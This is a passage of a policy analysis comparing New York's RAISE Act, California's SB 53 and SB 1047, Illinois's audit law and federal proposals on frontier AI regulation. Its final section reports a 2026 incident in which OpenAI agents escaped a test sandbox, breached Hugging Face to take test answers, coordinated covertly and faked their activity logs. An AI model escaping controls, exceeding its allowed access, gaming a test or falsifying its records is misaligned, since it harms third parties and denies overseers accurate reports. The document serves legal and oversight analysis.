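The sponsors recovered much of what they had wanted on reporting, but neither of the binding provisions. They did make a small gain on the fine for repeat violations, since Hochul had offered $1 million for any violation.

The legislature then had to pass the replacement. PolicyRisk's *S 8828* (2026) records that the Senate approved it by 58 votes to 1 on 28 January 2026. The Assembly passed it on 11 March, and Hochul signed it on 27 March.

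### What the gains were worth

The 72-hour deadline applies to fewer events than it did in the June act. Under that act, a company had to report the theft of a model's weights if the theft gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Under the final text from the New York State Senate, it has to report a theft only if someone dies or is injured. The company still has to report one kind of event before anyone is hurt: a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke deception, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

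The new wording for safety plans may change little. Michael Atleson, a lawyer at DLA Piper, thought a framework might look the same without the words "in detail", according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the two states' required frameworks as identical.

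The new office is probably the most valuable gain. Michael Borgia of the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine told Cybersecurity Law Report that putting the Department of Financial Services in charge was "extremely significant" because the department is among the country's most aggressive technology regulators. The office can also write rules, though not ones that limit what companies release. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that California gave the agency in charge of SB 53 no broad rulemaking power.

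The attorney general still enforces the law but lost some direct access to information. The act as passed by the New York State Senate required developers to send incident reports to the attorney general and to show their safety plans on request, with only the redactions that federal law required. Now the new office receives the reports and must consider passing them on. The office can require companies to send it their frameworks, but the act itself does not.

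### Losses besides the ban and the fines

The change from computing cost to revenue excludes companies that train expensive models before they sell much. Transformer gives the example of Safe Superintelligence, founded by the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever, which the June act would probably have covered. Under the final text, such a company must still publish a short report when it releases a frontier model, and must report critical incidents. But the section on penalties mentions only large frontier developers, so the attorney general cannot use it to fine a smaller one that ignores these duties.

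The June act's rule on distilled models was meant to cover companies such as China's DeepSeek, which reportedly trained its models on the outputs of larger ones. "They just let China off the hook," one of Lapowsky's sources said of Hochul's proposal.

The sponsors also gave up about nine months, since the final act takes effect in January 2027 instead of March 2026.

The legislature removed the whistleblower section before the bill reached Hochul. According to a reader's comment on thezvi's blog post *RTFB*, the section was in the 3 June print but not in the next one, six days later. The final text also lacks whistleblower protection, although most of it comes from SB 53, which has some. No public account explains the omission. On this point the law is weaker than California's, although Gounardes called it "the strongest law in the country".

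### Hochul's stated reasons

In her approval memo, a short message that New York governors can attach to a bill they sign, Hochul complained that the act was too vague and called the agreed changes "certain clarifications", according to *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025). That phrase understates the changes, which involved repealing nearly the whole text.

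Her complaint about vagueness has some basis. Borgia pointed out that a company could have read the June act as requiring it to report any incident that increased the risk of critical harm, even slightly. Ranjit Singh of the think tank Data & Society told Transformer that much would depend on how the attorney general interpreted "reasonable", though he said many laws have this problem. The ban's standard was similarly open to interpretation.

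But vagueness does not explain the lower fines or the change in which companies the act covers. A threshold of $100 million in computing costs is as specific as one of $500 million in revenue.

Hochul's memo also lists 72-hour incident reports among the requirements the deal would add. The June act already set that deadline, and her opening offer would have replaced it with 15 days. Berman and Oberfield similarly credit her with making clear that developers can blame third parties for a harm, which the June act already let them do.

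In her press release, Hochul gave a second reason: the law would create "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states". Matching California explains the new revenue threshold and the $1 million fine. But she accepted several differences from California's law, including a shorter deadline, higher repeat fines, a registration requirement and a new regulator, so uniformity alone did not require her to give up the ban.

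### Lobbying and campaign money

The American Innovators Network, a group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, ran the best-documented campaign against the act. In state disclosure records, Transformer found more than $250,000 worth of contracts between the group and lobbying firms. One firm promised "hyperlocal activation services", which included recruiting people for petitions and community outreach. The group also spent almost $60,000 on Google ads about the RAISE Act, and the ads appeared more than six million times. On its campaign page, *PROTECT NEW YORK’S TECH ECONOMY*, the group asked readers to tell Hochul to veto the act.

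The sponsors claimed in their New York State Senate press release that opponents had spent "millions" trying to kill or weaken the act. All the groups together may have spent that much, but Transformer traced less than half a million dollars to this group.

People on both sides also raised campaign money for Hochul. According to Dayen, Tech:NYC and the venture capitalist Ron Conway, who had opposed the act for months, both held fundraisers for her shortly before she proposed her rewrite. Supporters of the act held one too. Dayen's unnamed sources suggested that she had left the bill waiting to raise money from both camps. Troutman Pepper Locke's *New York Governor Signs Four AI-Related Bills; Vetoes Health Data Privacy Bill* reports that she acted on many bills from the same legislative session in those weeks, so the delay is weak evidence of that motive.

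Leading the Future, a super PAC (a group that can spend unlimited sums on elections), released its first attack ad against Bores the week Hochul made her offer. His congressional primary was more than six months away, so Lapowsky suggests the group may also have hoped to influence the governor. "My gut reaction is that the super PAC scared her," said one of Lapowsky's sources, who had seen the proposal but did not claim to know Hochul's thinking.

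Most of the super PAC's spending probably came later. It had spent roughly $8 million against Bores by the time he lost the primary in June 2026, according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*. A different super PAC spent $10 million supporting the winner, Micah Lasher. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) warns against treating the result as a simple victory for AI money. Hochul could not have known the outcome in December, so only the prospect of such spending could have affected her decision.

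Hochul also faced pressure to sign the act as passed. On 12 December, a group of parents, some of whom had lost children to harms they attributed to chatbots and social media, urged her to do so in a letter published by the Tech Oversight Project (2025). Labour groups and the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton also supported the act.

Companies asked for a text closer to SB 53, and some opponents of the act raised money for Hochul, before she proposed such a text. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* reports that technology lobbyists negotiated changes that brought the act closer to California's law. This suggests that lobbying shaped her proposal. There is much less evidence that donations or fear of the super PAC did, and her office denied that donations affect its decisions.

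Some opponents also got far less than they wanted. NetChoice and CCIA had asked for no law at all, and NetChoice's objection to compelled speech applies equally to the original and final texts. OpenAI and Anthropic were more satisfied. According to Andrews, both told The New York Times that having similar laws in two large states was good for AI policy.

### Trump's order against state AI laws

On 11 December, two days after Hochul made her offer, President Donald Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. Supporters of federal control had just failed to get a moratorium on state AI rules into the annual defence bill. The order directs federal agencies to challenge laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard". The administration's plans included Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to states' federal broadband funding. An executive order cannot repeal a state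 law, and both states' laws stay in force until Congress or a court acts, as Cooley notes.

Trump had announced the order earlier in the week, so Hochul may have expected it when she drafted her proposal. But the order gave her little reason to prefer SB 53's text. Davis Wright Tremaine considers California's law and the amended RAISE Act equally likely to be "prime targets". Bradford Newman, a lawyer at Eversheds Sutherland, told Cybersecurity Law Report that a challenge to New York's act was almost certain. He expected the government to argue that the act burdens trade between states and conflicts with federal policy. Both arguments would apply in much the same way to a disclosure law.

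The order did give Hochul a political reason to sign some version of the act. A Democratic governor who vetoed an AI safety bill that week would have appeared to be doing what Trump wanted. When she signed, she wrote on X that "the federal government doesn't care about protecting you from the harms of AI". Bores also presented the signing as a defeat for the president. The order may have made a veto less likely without making the original act more acceptable to her.

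### What a veto threat was worth

On paper, the legislature could have overridden a veto. New York's constitution requires the votes of two thirds of the members of each house, which is 100 of 150 in the Assembly and 42 of 63 in the Senate. The party totals thezvi gives for the act's passage add up to 119 to 22 in the Assembly and 58 to 1 in the Senate.

New York's legislature very rarely overrides a governor. Democrats cast 95 of the 119 votes in the Assembly, and they would have had to override a governor of their own party as she prepared to run for re-election. The Senate later approved the much weaker replacement by the same 58 to 1 vote, so the large majority in June probably did not show firm commitment to the ban. Andrews adds that the act would have died by pocket veto if Hochul had not acted by the end of the year. The legislature would then have had no formal veto to override.

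Legislators could also have passed the act again in January, but they would have faced the same governor and lobbyists. Their best argument in December was that her opening offer gave them very little. It copied California's law, which the covered companies already had to obey, so its main effect would have been to let New York's attorney general punish violations too. One of Lapowsky's sources saw little difference between signing that version and vetoing the act. If legislators agreed, they had little to lose by refusing the offer, which may be why she improved it within days.

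The improved offer was harder to refuse. Suppose a sponsor thought the final deal added 40 per cent as much to California's law as the original act would have. Rejecting the deal would then have made sense only if Hochul was more than 40 per cent likely to sign the original unchanged.

That chance was probably lower. In the same weeks, she vetoed a health privacy bill that technology companies had criticized as unworkable, so she was willing to reject a bill of this kind. In 2024, she had also used chapter amendments to narrow a law on automated decision-making in state government, according to Troutman Pepper Locke. No public account of the RAISE negotiation reports any change in position on the ban.

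Forecasts from the time do not settle whether the governor would have signed the act as passed. On the prediction market Manifold, the chance that the act would become law rose from 57 per cent in June to 80 per cent on 8 December, according to thezvi and *Consider calling the NY governor about the RAISE Act* (2025), a post urging readers to support the act. But those figures included the chance that a heavily weakened version would become law.

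Hochul would probably have refused to sign the act with the ban intact. She might have accepted a higher fine, since she had already agreed to triple the maximum for repeat violations and the size of a fine does not make a law vague. The sponsors may have sought a higher fine, but the published accounts do not show how hard they tried.

The legislature could still have kept the original act after Hochul signed it, because she could not withdraw her signature. If legislators had failed to pass the replacement, the June text would have remained law, including the ban. Atleson told Cybersecurity Law Report that companies would then have had to prepare to comply with that text, although he said nobody in the state government was treating its March start date as real. Legislators kept their promise to pass the replacement, presumably because a governor who could not rely on such promises would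 have good reason to veto bills instead of negotiating chapter amendments.

### Whether California's cuts caused New York's

SB 53 gave Hochul a finished text to propose in place of the June act, one that another large Democratic state had enacted and that the companies were already preparing to follow. Without it, her staff would have had to draft a replacement or negotiate the June act clause by clause, and she would have had to explain why her version was adequate.

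The long wait made this possible. If Hochul had received the act in June, she would have had to decide before SB 53 contained any disclosure duties. The sponsors might then have kept more of their text, but a veto would have been more likely, because trade groups were asking for one and she could not have pointed to a California law that companies had to obey anyway.

New York lost several provisions because of late changes to SB 53. In July 2025, that bill had a $10 million maximum fine, a revenue threshold of $100 million and a broader duty to report stolen model weights. If Wiener had kept those provisions, copying the bill would have brought them into New York's law, unless Hochul had been willing to argue that her state should have weaker rules than California. Copying the July version might even have restored the audits that New York's legislature had dropped.

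Hochul might still have weakened the act if California had passed a stronger law. She had narrowed the 2024 law on automated decisions without copying SB 53, and the industry's campaign against the RAISE Act began before SB 53 was a useful model. But the final New York text follows California's so closely on the fine, the revenue threshold and incident reports that the September cuts are the most likely cause of the changes to those provisions.

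SB 53 never contained a ban, so New York would have lost its own even if California had enacted the bill's July version uncut and Hochul had copied all of it.

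## Whether cut provisions could pass elsewhere or later

Illinois is the only state that has enacted one of the four provisions. Its SB 315 requires the largest AI companies to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, ten months after California's legislature struck a similar clause from SB 53. Legislators in California, New York and Congress have also returned to the subject, but so far their bills either leave audits voluntary or have not become law.

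### How audits passed in Illinois

The bill moved quickly once it had content. It had been a placeholder in the Senate since January 2025, and its sponsor, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, filed the first of four amendments on 11 May 2026. The Senate passed the bill ten days later by 52 votes to 5, and the House passed it on 27 May by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, a copy of the official history. The co-sponsors included the Republican leaders of both chambers.

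*Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill and that Anthropic sent representatives to the signing. The trade groups opposed it. TechNet told a committee on 20 May that private firms would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards to guide them. NetChoice, CCIA and the Chamber of Progress called the audits premature for similar reasons, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. The trade groups' published letters in California had not mentioned audits. In Illinois they openly criticized the audits, but no House member voted against the bill.

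New York's legislature dropped the audit requirement from the RAISE Act before passing it, and the final act has none. The law firm Latham & Watkins' comparison of California, New York and Illinois, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), confirms that only Illinois requires an audit. Two accounts get New York's history wrong and make it look as if Illinois resisted pressure that New York gave in to. The NYU Stern Center writes that New York passed an audit requirement and then removed it under industry influence, and Dougherty writes that New York requires a single audit when a company first becomes large enough. Because New York never passed an audit requirement, California is the better comparison for Illinois.

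### What the Illinois auditor has to do

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a yearly audit of a company's compliance with the act's rules on safety frameworks, release reports and public statements about risk. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting people who understand frontier model safety. The auditor may see unredacted versions of anything the company publishes under the act, but the company can require it to read them on the premises without taking notes or copies.

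| | SB 53 (July 2025) | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|
| First audits | 2030 | 2028 |
| Independence | Not defined | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other; payment cannot depend on the result |
| Promises too vague to check | Auditor must list them | No such duty |
| Internal controls | No specific duty | Auditor must assess them in detail |
| What the state receives | A summary, directly from the auditor | A redacted report, from the company |
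| What the public sees | Anonymized totals | A summary and the redacted report |
| Fine for an auditor who misreports | Up to $10,000 | None in the act |

The Illinois version gives the public much more information than SB 53 would have, because it identifies the company that fell short. But the state may receive less than it would have under SB 1047, which would have given the attorney general the full text of the auditor's report. In Illinois, the attorney general can request the report, but the company may still redact trade secrets and security details.

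The independence rule improves on SB 53 but is incomplete. It would clearly bar an auditor from owning shares in the company it audits. It is less clear whether a firm that also sells the company safety advice has a "financial interest" in it, and the company still chooses its auditor.

SB 53 dealt with vague promises better than the Illinois measure. The NYU Stern Center quotes a framework in which the developer says it "may also solicit external expert input". An auditor could find that the company had complied with that sentence whatever it did, and in Illinois the auditor would have no specific duty to point out the vagueness.

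A company that skips its audit faces a fine of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation. The attorney general can fine a company for failures described in an audit report, such as not following its own framework, but a bad report is not itself a violation.

Scott Wisor is policy director of the Secure AI Project, which co-sponsored SB 53 and helped shape the Illinois bill. He told Dougherty that a company could do everything in its framework, have the auditor confirm it, and still release something risky. He wants outside evaluators to judge whether models are ready for release, which would be closer to the certificate that SB 1047 briefly contained in June 2024.

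### How company positions changed

OpenAI's support for the Illinois bill was a large change from its earlier lobbying. It had opposed SB 1047 in 2024, and in August 2025 it asked Newsom to exempt companies that had signed European or federal safety agreements. In April 2026, Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told an Illinois Senate committee that the federal government was still best placed to lead, but that Illinois, California and New York could "lead in advancing aligned frameworks". By then, California and New York had nearly identical laws, so a company that mainly feared conflicting rules had less reason to fight a third built on the same text.

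Anthropic later changed its position and went further. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains why the company had preferred disclosure. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so detailed rules might have created useless paperwork and missed the real dangers, while disclosure would produce the evidence for better laws later. He counts SB 315 among the transparency laws Anthropic helped pass, which suggests the company did not see the law's audits as a major new restriction.

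Amodei now thinks it is time for binding rules. He compares frontier models to aircraft and wants outside experts to test them for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. Under his proposal, the government could then block or reverse the release of a model with unacceptable risks. In a policy document published the same month, Anthropic (2026) called for similar duties, including outside evaluation and accountability to the government.

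This is less of a reversal than it looks, because Amodei told Newsom in August 2024 that more prescriptive rules might make sense in two to three years, and the June essay came slightly earlier than that. His main evidence is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with a strong ability to find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic learned about that ability by building and testing the model, not through disclosure laws. Legislators may still have learned something from companies' filings under SB 53, but Amodei's essay is weak evidence that those filings would persuade people to adopt stricter rules.

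In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly, which goes further than any of the four cut provisions. Illinois's legislature had voted in May, so neither essay can explain the result there.

### Two readings of the Illinois vote

One reading is that California gave up its audits unnecessarily. Illinois's legislators faced many of the same trade groups, heard the best-known objection to audits, and still passed their bill with its audit clause almost unanimously. They could have dropped the clause to satisfy TechNet and still had a law much like California's. They also did not need years of experience with disclosure before requiring audits, since SB 53's July text would have introduced frameworks and audits together.

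The other reading is that the audit was easier to pass in Illinois because California and New York had already enacted similar laws. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the Illinois law as a third use of the same core template. Latham & Watkins says companies that already comply with the other two laws will need "only modest adjustments" for most of the Illinois duties, and no significant new spending for more than a year. The audit was the main new burden, so the two developers could accept it without also accepting a new kind of law.

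Circumstances had also changed. Representative Daniel Didech, the House sponsor, said at the signing that there had already been an "AI-inspired mass shooting" and that someone had used AI to attack a water utility. He also alluded to Mythos. Edly-Allen spoke of acting "before a preventable catastrophe occurs" in a statement from the Illinois Senate Democrats. The best-known incident of the year, in which OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, came after the legislature had voted.

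Illinois was also an easier state for such a law. Newsom had to consider that most leading AI companies are based in California, whereas few of them have much in Illinois that they could move elsewhere. Pritzker is a billionaire who has largely paid for his own campaigns, so he depended less on industry donors. He also signed despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state AI laws, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, but Newsom and Hochul had defied the administration too.

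The second reading better explains why OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, but it does much less to justify the cut in California. An earlier law probably helped Illinois, though that law could have included audits. If SB 53 had passed with its July clause, Illinois could have copied that clause too, and the companies would have had the same reason to want matching rules. Removing the audits helped Illinois only if SB 53 would otherwise have failed.

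The Illinois vote makes that somewhat less likely, since it shows that by the spring of 2026 an audit clause could attract support from large developers and votes from both parties. It doesn't show what Newsom would have done the previous September, before Mythos and before OpenAI accepted a common state approach.

Illinois's legislators restored only the audits. They copied the $1 million fine for a first violation, the $500 million revenue threshold and the rule that companies must report stolen model weights only if someone dies or is injured. All three come from cuts California made in August and September 2025. When one state weakens a bill that others use as a model, the other states copy the weaker text unless someone makes a point of changing it.

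### Auditors without audits in California

California returned to AI auditing in September 2026 with two laws, neither of which requires an audit. SB 813 lets the state recognize "independent verification organizations", outside bodies that check AI systems against safety criteria. To be recognized, an organization must show the Government Operations Agency that it has expertise, independence and documented methods. Kalkar and colleagues point out that SB 813 does not require developers to use these organizations. AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029.

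SB 1047 would have given the same agency the power to write binding rules for auditors. California has thus enacted a version of that bill's system for supervising auditors, but without its audit requirement. The system may still help if the legislature tries again to require audits, because a list of recognized organizations would partly answer a common objection to SB 53's audits, that nobody could tell who was qualified to do them.

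Illinois, by contrast, requires audits but does not license or recognize auditors, so each company must decide whether a firm meets the act's standard of competence. Latham & Watkins expects few firms to qualify at first, because ordinary auditors often lack AI safety expertise and safety researchers often lack auditing experience. A company could consult California's list when choosing an auditor for Illinois, although neither law requires it to.

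Other states have been even more cautious. Connecticut created a pilot programme in May 2026 with up to five approved organizations, and Virginia ordered a study of whether such organizations would be useful. Of the five enacted measures that Kalkar and colleagues listed in October 2026, only Illinois's requires an AI developer to submit to an outside check. Its near-unanimous vote was therefore unusual, and is not evidence that mandatory audits had become easy to pass everywhere.

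### A second RAISE Act

Gounardes, who sponsored the original RAISE Act in the New York Senate, introduced a much stronger bill with Assemblymember Jordan Wright at the end of October 2026. According to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026), the bill would cover companies that have spent more than $1 billion over three years on developing frontier models. That would include some well-funded companies with no products to sell, which Hochul's revenue test exempts from the original act's main duties.

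State-licensed examiners would evaluate each company's safety practices and risk assessments. This goes further than the Illinois audit because an examiner could conclude that a company's assessment was wrong. Ben Snyder of Encode, which supports the bill, told StateScoop that the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face breach had only a few days and limited access to company information. An examiner with legal powers might learn more, depending on what the bill lets examiners demand.

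The attorney general could ask a court to halt dangerous activities, including by restricting a model's deployment in New York. This would bring back the court orders that Hochul removed. The ban she also removed would have applied to every release without any action by the state, whereas under the new provision, as StateScoop describes it, the attorney general would have to learn of the danger and then persuade a judge. To help the state learn of such dangers, companies would have to report a significant increase in a model's risk within 72 hours and send quarterly reports on how much of their AI research they had automated.

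The bill would also let a state office limit the computing resources a company uses for training models and for automated research, if necessary to reduce catastrophic risk. Neither SB 1047 nor the original RAISE Act contained a provision that strong.

New York's two-year legislative term ends in December 2026, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill in January 2027. Supporters of the original act called it a first step, and they introduced a stronger bill within a year of its signing. Hochul would not accept a milder limit in December 2025, and the new bill's chances depend largely on whether the incidents since then have made a governor more willing to sign a limit.

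### Proposals in Congress

Several proposals in Congress resemble the provisions the states cut, as the table shows. They range from introduced bills to drafts and statements of principle.

| Proposal (2026) | Closest cut provision | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, House discussion draft (June) | Audit | Twice-yearly audits by licensed evaluators |
| FRONTIER AI Act (July) | Audit | Assessments every six months to verify that developers are reducing catastrophic risks |
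| House "kill switch" bill (July) | Shutdown duty | Let the government shut down or restrict risky models |
| Senate draft (September) | Duty of care; deployment ban | Make developers design against catastrophic risks; let the government block unsafe models |
| House Democrat's draft (October) | Liability | Make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers |
| Anthropic's draft bill (October) | Deployment ban | Let the government act against an "imminent catastrophic risk" |
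| Amodei's principles (November) | Audit; deployment ban | Require outside testing; let the government block risky training |

The Senate draft comes closest to SB 1047. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which relies on Reuters reporting, says that John Thune, the majority leader, has been negotiating it with Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. Developers would owe a duty of care, and a company could go to federal court to challenge a decision to block its model. The general idea behind SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, now has some support from leading Republicans, but in mid-September the senators had still not published a text and disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

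The "kill switch" bill followed the breach of Hugging Face. It would let the government stop a model, according to *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). That power is closer to the shutdown orders in early versions of SB 1047 than to the duty SB 1047 placed on developers.

The House draft could go further on liability than California ever did. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes it as a way to help people harmed by AI sue for damages, whereas SB 1047 gave victims no new right to sue. But the draft came from a single House Democrat while Republicans controlled the chamber, so it is weak evidence that such a rule could pass.

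Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October, is weaker than Amodei's June essay. The essay proposed letting the government block a model with "unacceptable risks". Under the draft, according to Kalkar and colleagues, the government could act only if it found an imminent catastrophic risk from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control that could cause at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

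The word "imminent" in Anthropic's draft makes a large difference. If tests showed that a model would probably help a skilled criminal make a dangerous pathogen within two years, a court could well have found that risk unreasonable under SB 1047 or the original RAISE Act, which would have made releasing the model illegal. Under the draft, the developer could argue that a danger two years away is not imminent. The draft would also override some state laws, although Anthropic promised to rewrite that part, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

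In November, Amodei (2026) proposed still stronger rules in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*: mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, and government power to block risky training. Companies would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. SB 1047 would have banned a company from using a finished model this way only if the use posed an unreasonable risk. A fixed wait would be easier to enforce because nobody would have to prove how dangerous the model is, but it would also delay safe models.

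Few people in Washington have welcomed the plan, which met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic (Terry, 2026, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*). Axios reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture". A developer's support helps a bill, as it did in Illinois, but it can also make people suspect that the developer wants rules its competitors will find harder to meet.

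Some of these proposals would also take power away from the states. The Great American AI Act would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. If Congress passed it soon, the act could stop Illinois's audits before they began, though the act's own audits would partly replace them. A safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Companies may accept federal audits in exchange for the bar on state laws, but state legislators have no comparable concession to offer them.

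Illinois's legislators prepared for a federal law differently, by letting a company comply with federal rules in place of the state's only if the federal rules require substantially equivalent or stricter audits. This preserves the audit requirement if Congress passes a weaker law that leaves state laws in force, but not if Congress overrides the Illinois act.

In November 2026, members of both parties formed a caucus to write AI safety legislation (Wheatley, 2026, *Lawmakers form bipartisan caucus to create meaningful AI safety legislation*). By early December, Congress had enacted none of the proposals in the table. Its term ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

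### The ban and the duty of care

As of early December 2026, no state has had a ban on releasing dangerous models in force, or a duty of care that the attorney general can enforce with damages, as in SB 1047. The only possible exception is the week in March 2026 when New York's original act may technically have applied. The Illinois act also contains no duty to be able to shut a model down. It creates no new right for victims to sue, but does not change their existing rights.

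Connecticut has moved slightly in the other direction on liability. According to Kalkar and colleagues, a company that passes a check under the state's pilot programme can use the result as supporting evidence in a civil case. That gives companies a reason to volunteer for outside checks, but could also make it harder for an injured person to prove that the company was careless.

Only two governors have decided on a bill with a release ban. Newsom vetoed California's in 2024, and Hochul had New York's replaced in 2025. Both decisions came before Mythos, the Hugging Face breach and Amodei's call for binding rules, so they don't reliably predict what a governor would do in 2027. Audit requirements failed twice in California and once in New York before becoming law in Illinois, so a ban could still pass after two failures. But large developers may be much less willing to support a state ban,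 because it can stop them from selling their main product, while an audit checks whether they kept their own promises.

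## What the cuts changed, tested on the same facts

This section applies each text to the same two cases to show what the removed provisions would have done. The first is the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, and the second is a hypothetical release of a model that can help build a biological weapon. The comparison assumes each text was in force at the time and covered the models involved, although only SB 53 was in force in July 2026.

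### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI (2026) published its first account on 21 July and added to it over the following week. The company was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. It ran GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal prototype without the filters that normally block high-risk hacking. The models had no direct internet access, but they could install software through an internal service. They exploited a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access.

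The models then inferred that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, might have the answers to the test. They broke in, partly with stolen credentials, and took the answers from its production database. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. Hugging Face stopped the attack and announced the breach on 16 July.

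A monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert on 27 June, weeks before the Hugging Face breach. Responders traced the alert to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. On-call staff decided the test could continue, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports.

OpenAI later let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, study the agents' behavior. About 1,200 agents had found the message board and 700 had joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Agents had also faked parts of their own activity logs.

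### Whether OpenAI had to report it

SB 1047, as passed by the California Legislature, gave developers 72 hours to report a safety incident to the attorney general. Such incidents included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" and a critical failure of technical controls. The breach fits both descriptions, but an incident counted only if it also demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm.

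The state could have argued that agents able to break out of a test and into another company might also break into a power grid. OpenAI could have replied that the damage was small and that it had locked the prototype away. The state would probably have had the better argument, because the bill's standard was increased risk rather than damage already done. Wiener told Mission Local that he believes SB 1047 would have covered the incident.

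The RAISE Act as passed used a similar test and the same deadline, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the breach in New York too.

Under SB 53 as enacted, OpenAI probably did not have to report the breach. Three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm. The first is access to a model's weights that causes death or injury, the second is loss of control that causes death or injury, and the third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. There is no sign that the breach injured anyone or caused catastrophic damage, so none of the three applies.

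The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" and must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, found it uncertain whether the incident met each of these conditions and considered the last one the hardest to meet. They wrote in July, when nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The faked logs make deception easier to show but do not show whether catastrophic risk had increased.

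KQED overstates the law in reporting that it expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. ExploitGym tested hacking, and there is no sign that OpenAI designed it to make models deceive their developer.

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report. His office receives the reports, so companies will take his view seriously, though a court could disagree.

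The September 2025 amendments may have determined whether OpenAI had to report the breach. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, they narrowed "certain categories" of incident to those that actually result in harm. Theft of weights was one of these categories. Loss of control was probably another, because it is the only other category in the final list that requires death or injury. If loss of control was included, OpenAI would probably have had to report the breach to the attorney general within 15 days under the July version.

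Arnold and Llerena point out that New York's rewritten act defines a critical safety incident in the same words as SB 53. The 72-hour reporting deadline that the act's sponsors won back does not apply to events outside that definition.

The report's timing would also have depended on when the deadline started to run. If the 27 June alert had given OpenAI enough reason to believe that an incident had occurred, SB 1047 would have required a report by 30 June, well before the breach. But the agents were still inside OpenAI's own network then, so the company could have denied that the risk of a critical harm had increased. If the deadline had started to run only when OpenAI traced the attack to its agents, the state would have received the report at about the time of the public statement.

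A report under SB 53 would not have contained much either. The state's form has fields for the date, a short description, why the event qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model. OpenAI's voluntary statement was more informative.

### Auditors and the attorney general

Only SB 1047 would have required an audit by 2026. The first audit might not have been finished by June, and an auditor would have been unlikely to find an unknown flaw in another company's software. But the auditor would have had to assess the developer's internal controls in detail, which could have included the rules for stopping a test after an alert. SB 53's audits would not have begun until 2030, so removing them did not affect this case.

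An auditor might have been more useful afterwards. OpenAI limited METR and Redwood's investigation to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May, according to Mission Local. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how it had responded. SB 1047 would have entitled the auditor to the unredacted materials needed for the audit and required it to report any violations it identified.

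The release ban would not have helped the state much, because SB 1047 exempted "reasonable evaluation" of a model and the RAISE Act exempted testing altogether. The attorney general could still have sued under SB 1047 for a lack of reasonable care, arguing that OpenAI had switched off its filters and carried on after an alert. OpenAI could have answered that a test of hacking ability has to run without those filters, and that it believed it had kept the models off the internet. To win, the state would have had to show an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which is harder than showing that the test was careless.

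If the state had proved a violation, it could probably have obtained a fine as well as a court order, because SB 1047 allowed fines for violations that caused theft or harm to property.

The shutdown duty would have added little, because OpenAI's staff apparently could have stopped the test on 27 June and chose not to. The shutdown conditions in the company's own safety plan also might not have covered such an alert.

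The attorney general has a narrower case under SB 53. The law requires a large developer's framework to cover the risks of using models internally, including the risk that a model will get around oversight. The state can seek a fine if OpenAI broke a promise in its framework, but the weak test environment does not itself violate the law.

The table assumes that OpenAI knew enough to start the reporting deadline.

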